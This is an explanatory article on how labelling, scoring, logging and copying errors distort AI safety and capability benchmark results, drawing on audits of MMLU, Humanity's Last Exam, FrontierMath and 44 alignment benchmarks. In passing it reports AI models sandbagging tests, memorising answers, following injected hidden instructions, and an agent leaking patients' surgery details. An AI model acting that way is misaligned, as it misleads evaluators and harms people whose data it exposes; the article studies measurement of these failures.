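# How often bookkeeping errors corrupt AI safety benchmark results and leaderboards

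## What a bookkeeping error is and where one can enter a safety score

AI safety benchmarks test whether an AI system behaves harmfully or could help a person do harm. Each benchmark has a fixed set of prompts or tasks and a rule for scoring the responses. Developers, outside testers and regulators use the scores to compare systems and judge how much risk they pose.

A bookkeeping error is a plain mistake in the clerical work of producing a score. One can enter a safety score when people label the prompts, a program marks the responses, a log stores them, a script averages the marks, or someone copies the average into a table. The error can change the published number even though the AI system's behavior is the same. Researchers know only roughly how often this happens. Most audits have looked at tests of general ability, such as mathematics and programming, and fewer have looked at safety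 tests.

### Benchmarks, leaderboards and system cards

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato et al., 2025) defines a benchmark as a combination of test datasets and performance metrics that a research community shares to compare models. Safety benchmarks use this format to measure harm instead of skill. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann et al., 2026) found that 79% of the 210 safety benchmarks it reviewed rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of passes and failures. One familiar kind, the refusal test, measures how often a model declines harmful requests and, in many versions, how often it wrongly declines harmless ones.

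A leaderboard is a public ranking of models by score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) launched one that combines four public evaluations with one of the firm's own. It ranks models on how reliably they refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) presents another, in which the research organisation FAR.AI ranks the safeguards of four models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break them.

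A system card is a developer's technical report on a model, covering its abilities, safety tests and known limits. In the card for Claude Opus 5, for example, Anthropic reports how often the model responds harmlessly to harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones. Outsiders often have to take such figures on trust. In its *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Simula concluded that it cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, because they depend on internal testing frameworks, large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer publicly. Simula also found similar practices at other leading developers.

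These numbers inform decisions. Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to be central to how the European Union's AI Act classifies general-purpose models with systemic risk. OpenAI acknowledges in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that flawed evaluations can misrepresent safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release.

### One refusal test, from label file to published table

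A hypothetical refusal test has 200 prompts, 120 harmful and 80 harmless. A model passes a harmful prompt by refusing and a harmless one by answering, and its score is the share of all 200 prompts it passes. One model refuses 108 of the harmful prompts and answers 76 of the harmless ones. It passes 184, so its correct score is 92.0%.

Scoring starts with a label file, in which annotators mark each prompt as harmful or harmless. These labels are the answer key against which a program scores the model's responses. Suppose an annotator marks "How do I kill a Python process?", a routine question about stopping a computer program, as harmful. The model answers it, as it should, but loses the point, and its score drops to 91.5%.

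The scorer, which is code or a model, then turns each response into a mark. A simple scorer searches for phrases such as "I can't help". If the programmer typed a straight apostrophe and ten of the model's refusals contain a curly one, the scorer counts those ten as compliance. The model now has 174 passes and a score of 87.0%.

The run log stores every prompt, response and error message. Suppose the connection fails on eight harmful prompts that the model would have refused, and the scoring rules exclude failed calls. The log then holds eight blank responses, each with an error message. A script that ignores the error messages finds no refusal phrase in these responses and marks them as failures. It reports 176 passes out of 200, or 88.0%. Under the rules, the score should be 176 out of 192, or 91.7%.

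An analyst then calculates the headline figure by averaging the two category rates, 90% and 95%, to get 92.5%, although the rules call for the share of all 200 prompts. Finally, someone entering the result in the published table types 90.2 instead of 92.0. Anthropic (2026) corrected a publication error in June of that year, changing the "alignment risk" in a system card's summary from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document.

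The invented slips differ a good deal in how many results they affect. A wrong label affects one item (a question, prompt or task), whereas a fault in the code recurs on every response of the same form. The averaging slip makes the model look safer than it is, while the others make it look less safe.

### A test for bookkeeping errors

A bookkeeping error is a mistake in labelling, scoring, logging, calculating or copying that makes a result differ from what someone would get by applying the benchmark's stated rules to the underlying records. All five slips above meet this definition.

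In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) checked the answer keys of nine benchmarks of rule-based decisions against the benchmarks' own written rules, then re-scored stored responses without running the model again. In one tax benchmark, the form requires a zero when a subtraction gives a negative number. The program that produced the key skipped that step, and restoring it changed 27 of 300 answers. Such a case can be settled without a view on tax policy. For a factual question, the rule is even simpler, because the key is supposed to hold the right answer.

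Two testers can publish different scores for the same model without either making a mistake, as long as each score follows the tester's own stated rule. When Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined a question, a second model could answer in its place. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, Artificial Analysis included these fallback answers in its scores, while the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included them and one that counted every refusal as a failure.

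A score can pass the test and still be misleading for several other reasons, one of which is sampling noise. With a true pass rate of 92%, the standard error on 200 prompts is √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200), or about 1.9 percentage points, so a fresh draw of 200 similar prompts could easily produce 90% or 94%. Re-scoring the original 200 would still give 92.0%. Using more prompts reduces this noise but doesn't fix a scorer that misreads apostrophes.

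Training on the test is a different problem from a bookkeeping error. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) showed that every leading model the company examined could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the problem text for some tasks in that programming benchmark. The scores on those tasks may be calculated correctly and still overstate how well the models would do on new ones.

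Deliberate gaming usually leaves the rules and records in agreement too. Eriksson and colleagues mention "sandbagging", in which a developer programs a model to underperform on a test. Falsifying a number, however, breaks that agreement just as a typing slip does, and an auditor who sees only the table cannot tell which happened. The definition requires a mistake, so it excludes falsification, but counts of errors may well include some.

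Finally, a benchmark may measure the wrong thing. Yu and colleagues object that researchers treat refusal rates as real-world outcomes, although halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve harm. A team could run the invented test without error and still learn little about harm outside the laboratory.

### Three hard cases

Ambiguous questions are the hardest to classify. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt from AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, that asks in thick slang for a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". The prompt tests for negative stereotypes, and "bird" means a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about actual birds scored better. If two careful people could apply the rules and reach different results, there is no single correct result to check the score against. Such a prompt is a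 defective item and counts toward the item error rate, the share of a benchmark's items whose key, label, wording or test is wrong. It is a bookkeeping error only if the benchmark's own text makes clear which meaning is intended.

Xiao and Cai make a similar distinction. They call a decision "underdetermined" when the visible information leaves it open, and they do not treat that as proof of the opposite answer. They also found an intermediate case in PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether recorded actions broke a policy. In that benchmark, 279 groups of identical inputs had conflicting labels. A rule that gives each input one label cannot produce such conflicts, so something went wrong, but the conflict alone does not show which label to change.

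It is easier to decide whether a strict judge has made an error, provided the rules are clear. A judge is a scorer that is a language model or a trained classifier. Suppose a judge fails a response that refuses a request for a poison recipe and then adds general advice on storing chemicals. If the written criteria count any related detail as compliance, the judge applied them correctly, even if the result looks harsh. If they allow general advice, the judge made an error. If they don't cover it, the fault lies in the vague rule. Truong and colleagues give a more clear-cut example from a mathematics benchmark, where a scorer accepted "15" and rejected "15.0", which is an error because the task was to find the right number.

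A poor statistical model is not normally a bookkeeping error. Yu and colleagues criticise benchmark authors for presenting observed frequencies as probabilities of unsafe behaviour, typically without confidence intervals. This is a weakness in the method, because anyone who follows the same method will get the same figure. Reporting a 95% interval when the script computes a 90% one would be a bookkeeping error.

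### Error rates in spreadsheets and psychology papers

Auditors have studied errors in other hand-maintained records for decades (Panko (1998), *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, is an early example). Panko (2016), *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, combines 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people made mistakes in 3.9% of cells on average. Inspectors who spent several days on each of 85 working spreadsheets found errors in 94% of them. The two figures are consistent because small error rates compound. If each cell has a 1% chance of being wrong, a total that depends on 100 cells has a 63% chance of including at least one mistake. In psychology, Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015), *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*, used statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values (the usual measure of statistical significance) from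 the statistics printed beside them. Of 258,105 p-values in eight journals, 9.7% did not match the recalculated value. Benchmark teams rely more on scripts than on typed cells, so these rates do not apply to them directly, but Panko also cites large industrial code inspections that found errors in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines.

### Four meanings of "how often"

*A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* warns that the frequency of errors depends on how they are defined, the stage at which they are counted and the setting. The psychology data show that the unit of counting matters too. Nuijten and colleagues found a mismatch in 9.7% of p-values. Of the articles that reported such p-values, 49.6% had at least one mismatch, and 12.9% had at least one large enough that it may have changed a conclusion. One journal had the highest share of affected articles (57.6%) but one of the lowest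 error rates per p-value (9.0%), because its articles contained so many p-values.

For benchmarks, "how often" can refer to the share of wrong items, of affected benchmarks, of changed rankings or of changed conclusions. The share of wrong items is the most basic measure. *ATBench* (2026) describes a safety benchmark of 1,000 trajectories (stored records of what an AI agent did during a task). Two reviewers checked every trajectory before release. They changed the safe-or-unsafe verdict on five, or 0.5%. They also changed 165 of the finer labels that describe the source of the risk, the type of failure and the resulting harm, so the error rate depends on which labels are counted.

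The share of affected benchmarks rises with benchmark size. At an item error rate of 1%, a 200-item test has an 87% chance of containing at least one wrong item, and a test with thousands of items almost certainly contains several. A finding that most benchmarks contain errors would therefore reveal little. The share also depends on what counts as a bookkeeping error. In *Just Ask Jev*, Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested an automated detector on 44 benchmarks of alignment failures such as deception and sycophancy, and their audit put the labels of eight in a defect category. Four of these had a faulty scoring rule or judge. In the other four, the labels depended on annotations that the detector did not see, which is not a bookkeeping error by the test above.

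Whether an error changes a ranking or conclusion depends on how close the competing scores are and where the decision threshold lies. Suppose that, in the invented test, a rival model has a correct score of 91.0% and the developer requires at least 90% before release.

| Stage of the slip | Published score | Ahead of the rival? | Above the release threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.0% | Yes | Yes |
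| Label file | 91.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Scorer | 87.0% | No | No |
| Run log | 88.0% | No | No |
| Average | 92.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Published table | 90.2% | No | Yes |

All five slips corrupt the score. Three cause a rank reversal, meaning that correcting the error changes which of two systems ranks higher, and two would block the release. The reversals assume that the rival escaped the same fault. If its refusals also contained curly apostrophes, the scorer bug would lower both scores and might leave their order unchanged. Outside safety, *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) reports that correcting annotations shifted 16 systems for writing database queries by five places on average.

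### Why audits of flagged items run high

Checking every item takes a lot of work, so auditors usually pick out suspicious ones first. The error rate among those items measures how well the auditors picked, so it can't be used as the error rate for the whole benchmark.

In an audit of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models on 5,406 questions and found that 63 of 69 disputed answer keys were wrong, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). That is 91% of the disputed questions and about 1.2% of all those tested. The 1.2% is a minimum, since wrong keys may remain among the undisputed questions.

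The error rates in OpenAI's two audits of programming benchmarks also depend on which tasks are counted. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, chosen because one of its models did not solve them consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is at least about 16% of all 500 tasks. For the later SWE-Bench Pro, reviewers judged 249 of the 731 tasks broken, and OpenAI gave that full-set rate, 34.1%. Those 249 are 87% of the 286 tasks that were flagged.

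An auditor who checks only responses marked as failures will find answer keys and tests that reject good responses, but will miss those that accept bad ones. The missed errors are arguably worse in a safety benchmark, because they make a model look safer than it is.

The safety evidence also comes from selected cases, so it doesn't show how common errors are across a benchmark. Truong and colleagues had experts read the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. In AIR-Bench, the safety benchmark in that group, those 50 items are less than 1% of the 5,693 prompts. Xiao and Cai say that their selected findings do not estimate the overall error rate either.

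An auditor can get closer to a true rate by also checking unflagged items. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, did this for seven benchmarks, mostly of general ability. Using an AI model for the verdicts, they judged 81% of flagged items mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of unflagged ones. Their method flagged only 874 of 19,164 items, so applying each rate to its group gives roughly 710 doubtful items among the flagged and 550 among the rest, or 6% to 7% of all items. The method had therefore left around four in ten of the doubtful items unflagged.

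## Wrong answer keys in widely used benchmarks

Auditors have studied answer keys more closely than any later stage of scoring. Nearly all of these audits cover tests of general ability, such as school arithmetic, university exams and research mathematics, so their error rates apply to safety tests only by analogy. Makers of safety benchmarks also write, copy and check questions by the hundred, so they may make similar mistakes.

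In 2021, Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller searched ten popular test sets of images, text and audio for wrong labels. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels and crowd workers checked them. The researchers estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten sets. Many of the labels named something simple, such as the object in a photograph. Later audits have covered harder questions, and most have found higher error rates.

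### How a wrong answer gets into the key

Some answer keys are wrong because the question writer made a mistake. One problem in SVAMP, a set of school-level word problems, describes 14 bags holding 28 cookies and asks how many bags there are. The stored answer is 2, the number of cookies per bag. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cite it as an example of a question that needs only a corrected answer.

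Copying questions from their sources adds more mistakes. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects, consists of questions that students collected from free online sources. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) found cases where the source listed B as the correct answer and MMLU listed C. Some college chemistry questions that ran over several lines in the original were split incorrectly, so part of the question became option A and option D was lost. The team also suspects that the correct option was sometimes removed when questions were cut from five options to four.

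Other questions have no single right answer, but the answer key lists one. MMLU's law questions assume American law without specifying it, and one econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. SQuAD2.0, a reading test, includes by design questions that can't be answered from the passage. Vendrow and colleagues traced one of these to a worker who had changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question, producing "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?"

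Errors can also pass from one dataset to another. MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, reuses many of its questions, and Gema and colleagues report that some of MMLU's errors remain. MMLU may itself have inherited errors. Its formal logic questions come mostly from a publisher's website, and many have wrong answers. In one question, the answer key marks "(F and L) and not C" as correct and "F and L and not C" as incorrect, although the brackets don't change the meaning. Nobody knows whether this mistake was already on the website or was introduced in copying.

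Reviewers could catch most of these faults by working out each answer before looking at the key. This can take hours for hard questions, and organisers don't always require it.

Most auditors count ambiguous questions together with slips and copying mistakes, so their headline rates overstate the number of bookkeeping errors.

### MMLU-Redux

To build MMLU-Redux, Gema and colleagues drew 100 questions at random from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 5,700 in all, and had 14 experts annotate them by hand. The annotators checked, in order, whether the question was clear, whether the options were clear, whether exactly one option was correct, and whether that option matched the key. They also checked the question against its original source when they could find it.

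More than 9% of the sampled questions had some fault, but that figure gives every subject the same weight. After adjusting for the number of questions in each subject, the team estimated that 6.49% of MMLU's 14,042 questions, or roughly 910, are faulty. The adjusted rate is lower because the subjects with the highest fault rates tend to have fewer questions.

The rate is still far above the 1.2% minimum from Yue and Vance's audit of disputed keys, because the experts read every question in the sample and also counted questions with unclear wording or two right answers.

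Virology was the worst subject, with faults in 57 of 100 questions. In one question about the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks, the answer marked correct is to send American and European army teams to West Africa. Given the sample size, the true rate for the subject probably lies between 47% and 67%. The measured rate also depends on the reviewers. When three annotators judged the same virology questions, their agreement on whether a fault was present was 0.67 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 1.0 for formal logic.

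A little over half of the virology errors were wrong answer keys. The paper gives their share of the sample as 33% beside a chart and 30% in the main text, which suggests that someone updated only one of the numbers.

Gema and colleagues also compared the rankings of ten leading models before and after removing the faulty questions. In virology, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th to a four-way tie for first. The rise is less dramatic than it sounds, because the old rank came from a list of more than 50 models and the new one from a list of ten. Only 43 virology questions were left, and the ten models' new scores match 37 to 40 correct answers.

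Faulty answer keys can't explain some of the score changes. In human sexuality, GPT-4 fell from 91% to 43%. Even if 57 of every 100 questions had been faulty, as in virology, and GPT-4 had been marked correct on all of them, removing them would still leave it with 34 of 43, or 79%. The "before" scores came from HELM, a Stanford project that runs models on standard tests, so the comparison probably mixes the effect of correcting questions with differences between two sets of runs. The audit is strong evidence about how many questions are faulty, but much weaker evidence about rankings.

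Models should do badly on questions with wrong keys, and Gema and colleagues found that in most subjects they did. In professional law and formal logic, however, some did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones. The researchers think the models may have memorised the published answers during training. If so, a model can gain marks on a question with a wrong key because it has seen the test.

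### Fifteen "platinum" benchmarks

Vendrow and colleagues studied older benchmarks that developers had largely stopped using because the best models scored around 95%. Many researchers assumed that the remaining 5% was mostly noise in the answer keys. To test this, the team cleaned questions from fifteen benchmarks in mathematics, logic, reading, common sense, and the understanding of tables and images. They called the cleaned versions "platinum" benchmarks, meaning that a model that makes no mistakes should be able to score 100%.

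The researchers took random subsets of many of the larger benchmarks and gave every question to several leading models. A person inspected each question that at least one model missed. These reviewers corrected the key if only the answer was wrong and deleted the question if the wording was flawed. Their error counts are minimums because nobody inspected questions on which every model agreed with the key.

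The results separate wrong keys from bad questions better than most audits do. Excluding the image benchmark, the team started with 3,062 questions, deleted 310 (about 10%) as unusable and corrected the answers to 26 (under 1%). Some of the deleted questions also contained slips. One, from the school mathematics test GSM8K, begins with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty. An MMLU question about a curve was missing the equations that define it. The share of plain mistakes is therefore roughly between 1% and 11%, and probably closer to the low end.

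Deletion rates varied widely between benchmarks. The reviewers deleted no questions from two of the three logic samples. They deleted 193 of 750 from the three reading tests, mostly because the questions were too open-ended for any list of accepted answers to be complete. They deleted 352 of 600 from VQA v2.0, which asks about photographs. One of those asked whether a baby was wearing socks, but the answer was not visible in the photograph.

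These error rates are hard to quote. For GSM8K, the paper's introduction gives a rate of 5%, but the detailed counts show that the team deleted about 9% of the 300 questions they sampled. Both figures may be right for different versions of the work, but the second is almost twice the first.

In GSM8K and three other benchmarks, the share of faulty questions was higher than the error rates of the leading models. Those models must have matched the answer key on some questions that had no sound answer, either because they read an ambiguous question the way its writer did or because they had seen it before. Faulty questions can therefore raise a model's score as well as lower it.

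Cleaning the questions also exposed real failures. On most of the fifteen benchmarks, no model tested in January 2025 scored 100%. Most of the models answered incorrectly when asked about a person who stirs coffee with a pen and finds that "it got full of ink". They had to say whether "it" was the pen or the coffee. Before the cleaning, such failures were easy to dismiss as noise. A safety tester has the same difficulty with a model that passes 98% of a refusal test, because the other 2% might be harmful answers or bad labels, and someone has to read them to find out.

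### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known dispute over an answer key concerns Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. HLE tests academic knowledge, not safety. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 1,000 contributors wrote the questions, with a $500,000 prize pool and co-authorship of the paper as rewards.

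A question could enter review only if leading models failed to answer it. This rule keeps the exam hard, but it also favours questions with wrong keys, because a model that gives the true answer to such a question is marked wrong. The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 passed this filter. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of these passed, 2,100 of the 13,000 questions, or 16%, would have had wrong keys before human review. The 3% is invented, and some attempts were probably repeats of the same question, but the calculation shows how such a filter can multiply a small error rate by five.

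The human review that followed was limited. Reviewers had graduate degrees in the relevant fields, and each question went through two rounds, but the organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full. According to an early description of the process, they could skip full verification if it would take more than five minutes. After release, the organisers offered rewards to anyone who reported an error.

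In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, published an audit titled "About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam Chemistry/biology Answers are Likely Wrong". It estimated that 29% of the answers to chemistry and biology questions without images were likely wrong, plus or minus 3.7 points. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that the auditors combined human review with AI analysis. They counted an answer as wrong when it directly conflicted with peer-reviewed research.

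One of FutureHouse's examples asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a share of all terrestrial matter. The stored answer is oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists have made only a handful of atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is predicted to be a solid, may be too reactive to count as noble, and doesn't appear in published tables of the Earth's noble gases. Another question asks how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after being punctured in a sterile environment. The stored answer is one hour. FutureHouse and an outside expert interpreted the pharmacy standard to mean that the one-hour limit covers vials and that staff should use an ampoule immediately.

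The HLE team (Phan and colleagues) then ran its own check on biology, chemistry and health questions and found what it calls an expert disagreement rate of about 18%. It reports that the rate would have been 25% if one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as faulty. The stricter rule for counting a question as faulty accounts for seven of the eleven points between the two audits. The other four could easily be chance, since FutureHouse's margin of error reaches down to 25.3% and the two teams checked different sets of questions.

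Reviewing rules have this much influence because reviewers make mistakes too. If each reviewer wrongly objects to 5% of sound questions, and one objection is enough to count a question as flawed, three independent reviewers will count about 14% of sound questions as flawed, so adding experts makes an exam look worse. Under a consensus rule, reviewers can withdraw a mistaken objection, but a question's author can also persuade them to drop a correct one. In the HLE team's general audits, organisers, question authors and auditors discussed each objection until they agreed. The question authors had prizes and credit at stake, so this procedure may favour keeping questions.

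The team makes three arguments for its lower figure. In several cases, one reviewer knew of evidence the others had missed, such as a decades-old paper that confirmed the answer. Some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search won't find. And some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the available options, so reviewers should compare those options rather than look for the best answer overall.

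The point about the overlooked papers is convincing and a good reason to use several experts. The appeal to laboratory experience is weaker. The contributor rules did allow unpublished research, but Phan and colleagues also describe every question as having a solution that is "unambiguous and easily verifiable". If outside specialists cannot verify an answer, the question fails that standard even if its writer is right. The defence of "most plausible" options can apply only to multiple-choice questions, which make up 24% of the exam. Between 18% and 29% of the chemistry and biology questions are in serious doubt, but it is still unclear how many of those have a wrong key rather than a debatable one.

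Neither figure describes the whole exam, since HLE is 41% mathematics and only 18% biology, medicine and chemistry combined. The team estimates a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the full public set. It recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions, used their findings to remove or revise similar questions, and then repeated the exercise on 200 new ones. A plain count out of 200 would give 15.0% or 15.5%, so the team must have made some adjustment. With a sample of about 200, the true rate could reasonably be anywhere from 10% to 20%.

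That would have made a modest difference to early scores. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 25.3% on HLE. If 15.4% of the questions were impossible to get right, it answered about 30% of the rest correctly. The effect grows as models improve, because a perfect model would score about 85%. Phan and colleagues plan a regularly updated version, HLE-Rolling, for when models approach that score.

### FrontierMath

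FrontierMath had a much more careful review than HLE, but the first estimate of its error rate was still far too low. The research group Epoch AI built the benchmark, with funding from OpenAI, from unpublished mathematics problems that typically take specialists hours or days to solve. Besiroglu, Glazer and Olsson (2024) explain in *FrontierMath* that more than 60 mathematicians contributed and that expert peer reviewers checked every problem for correctness and ambiguity. A second group of reviewers then checked a random subsample and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch AI considered this rate comparable to those of other major benchmarks and promised more review and larger rewards for reported errors.

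The estimate stood for a year and a half. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed most of the flags were valid but waited for people to check them before releasing new scores. On 12 June, it released a second version, which addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

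| Part of FrontierMath | Before | Corrected | Removed | After | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 (undergraduate to advanced graduate level) | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (research level) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The original totals and the shares in each row are calculated from figures that Epoch AI published. Faulty problems were harder to repair in Tier 4, the hardest tier, where Epoch AI dropped 7 of 19, compared with 5 of 128 in the easier tiers. Tier 4 did not have the highest error rate, however.

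The most likely explanation for the jump from 5% to 42% is that the second reviewers in 2024 missed most of the errors. If the true rate was already 42%, they caught roughly one in eight. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap, because at that rate a random sample of 20 problems would contain at most one faulty problem only about once in 3,500 tries. However, the collection changed between the two reviews, and the later review may have counted smaller faults, so these differences could account for part of the increase.

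An early review could easily miss such errors. To be sure of an answer, a reviewer would have to solve the problem independently, which could take days. Reading the author's solution is quicker, but a reviewer can follow a plausible argument and miss the same gap the author missed. Models could not help in 2024, when the best of them solved fewer than 2% of the problems, but by 2026 they were strong enough for their answers to be worth comparing with the key. For benchmarks at the edge of human expertise, a low error rate from an early review may therefore reflect the reviewers' limited time more than the accuracy of the key.

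Wrong answer keys would have lowered FrontierMath scores. A program marks each answer right or wrong, so a model that correctly solved a problem with a wrong key would lose the mark. Models would rarely gain marks by matching a wrong key by luck, because the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. If a third of the keys were wrong, as the May notice suggested, a model that solved every problem would have scored only about 67% on the old version.

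Wrong keys affect the ranking of models less than their scores. If a third of the keys were wrong, two models that can solve 90% and 75% of the problems would score about 60% and 50%, as long as the faulty problems were no easier or harder for them than the rest. Correcting the keys would widen the gap from 10 points to 15 without changing the ranking. The ranking would change only if one model had lost many more marks than the other on the faulty problems, and a change is more likely when the scores are close. Wrong keys can also put a fixed threshold out of reach. If someone had planned to act when a model reached 70%, no model could have reached that score on the old version, because even one that solved every problem would have scored about 67%.

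### Comparing the audits

The error rates from these audits aren't directly comparable because the audits selected questions in different ways. A random sample can be used to estimate the rate for the whole benchmark, and a full review counts the errors directly, though both depend on how many errors the reviewers notice. Reviewing only flagged questions gives at best a minimum rate, and only if the errors are divided by the number of questions screened, not the number flagged. The table also includes three studies from the previous section for comparison.

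| How auditors chose the questions | Audit | Questions checked | What counted as an error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Gema and colleagues, MMLU | 5,700 | Wrong key, unclear wording, or no single right answer | Over 9% of the sample; 6.49% of MMLU after weighting |
| Random sample | Gema and colleagues, MMLU virology | 100 | The same | 57% |
| Random sample | Besiroglu and colleagues, FrontierMath in 2024 | A subsample | Any error needing correction | About 5% |
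| Sample, selection method not specified | Phan and colleagues, all of HLE | 200, after an earlier round of 200 | Expert objection that survived discussion | 15.4% |
| Chosen subjects | Phan and colleagues, HLE biology, chemistry and health | A subset | Expert disagreement after review by several experts | About 18%; 25% if one dissenter is enough |
| Chosen subjects | FutureHouse, HLE chemistry and biology | Questions without images | Conflict with published research | 29% |
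| Full review | Epoch AI, FrontierMath in 2026 | 350 | Any error that led to a correction or removal | 42% |
| Flagged subset | Vendrow and colleagues, 14 benchmarks without images | Those of 3,062 that at least one model missed | Wrong key or badly written question | At least 11% of the 3,062 |
| Flagged subset | Yue and Vance, MMLU | 69 disputed keys from 5,406 questions | Wrong key | 91% of those flagged; at least 1.2% of all |
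| Flagged subset | Truong and colleagues, nine benchmarks | The 50 most suspicious in each | Any flaw confirmed by experts | Up to 84% of those flagged |
| Flagged subset, plus a check of unflagged questions | Land and Bikel, seven benchmarks | Questions from a pool of 19,164 | Mislabelled or subjective, as judged by an AI model | 81% of flagged and 3% of unflagged |

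## Wrong labels in safety and alignment benchmarks

Most safety labels record a judgement about behaviour, such as whether a reply was harmful, deceptive or sycophantic (slanted to please the user). These labels can be harder to check than a maths answer, which a reviewer can verify by solving the problem, because checking them may require facts that nobody stored with the reply. Auditors have examined some safety tests directly, so evidence about wrong labels no longer has to come from benchmarks of school arithmetic and university exams.

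### What the stored record leaves out

Guo and colleagues point out that many alignment failures are relational, meaning that whether a reply counts as a failure depends on something outside it. A false statement is deceptive only if the model gives a different answer when nobody is pressing it to lie, so a reviewer needs to see that other answer. To recognise sycophancy, the reviewer needs to know what the model would have said without hearing the user's opinion. Prompt injection hides instructions in material the model reads, and a reviewer can spot a successful attack only by knowing which instructions came from the attacker.

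PrivacyLens tests whether AI agents leak private information, and its labels count only leaks of secrets on a stored list. One agent sent details of other patients' surgery to an outside charity, but the label is "no violation" because those details were not on the list. Another agent told a neighbour, who had asked, how much a fundraiser had collected, and the label is "violation" because the total was on the list. Both labels follow the rule, but a reviewer who saw the conversations without the field containing the list would probably reverse them.

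### An audit of 44 alignment benchmarks

For their September 2026 audit, Guo and colleagues ran five small open models on the 44 benchmarks, which cover ten kinds of failure, from sycophancy to power seeking. They labelled the results with each benchmark's own scorer, which gave them 7,193 labelled items. They then used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, to judge whether each item showed the failure. Where Jev and the labels disagreed on only a few items, one person read them all. Otherwise, that person read the ones on which Jev was most confident.

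The reader covered 24 benchmarks, including some for every kind of failure. Among them were HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench (compliance with harmful requests), MASK (lying), InjecAgent and Tensor Trust (prompt injection), PrivacyLens, and RAGTruth (claims that the source text does not support). Of the 311 items the reader reviewed one by one, Jev was wrong on 79 and the label was defective on 135. Another 75 were borderline because the label differed from a reasonable reading of the failure, and the reader left 22 unclassified. No second person checked these verdicts. As in other audits of flagged items, the counts are not an error rate. A single benchmark accounted for 83 of the 135 defective labels.

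The table shows what went wrong in the eight benchmarks with defective labels.

| Benchmark | What the label should record | What it recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection | Whether the model obeyed a hidden instruction | Whether it obeyed and also got the hidden task right |
| SycophancyEval (answers) | Whether the model deferred to the user's opinion | Whether the answer was wrong |
| SycophancyEval (feedback) | Whether the model dropped all criticism of the user's own work | An inconsistent reading of "no criticism" by the judge |
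| AbstentionBench | Whether the model answered when it should have admitted uncertainty | A verdict that changed with the choice of judge |
| MACHIAVELLI (four versions) | Whether the model chose the more harmful or power-seeking option | Whether it chose the option with more annotated consequences, which the text of the item does not show |

Open-Prompt-Injection gives a model one task and hides a second in the data. It counts an attack as successful only if the model answers the hidden task correctly, so it misses cases where the model follows the hidden instruction but gets the answer wrong. In one item, the model was asked to decide whether a text was hateful, but the data ended with an order to ignore this and say whether a message was spam. The model answered "spam", which was wrong, so the attack was labeled a failure. The official labels show 211 successful attacks in 300 attempts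 (70%). Guo and colleagues counted every response that answered the hidden task, right or wrong, and got 293 (98%). The rule made the model look safer than it was because it often got the hidden tasks wrong, and a more capable model that obeyed just as often would have looked more vulnerable.

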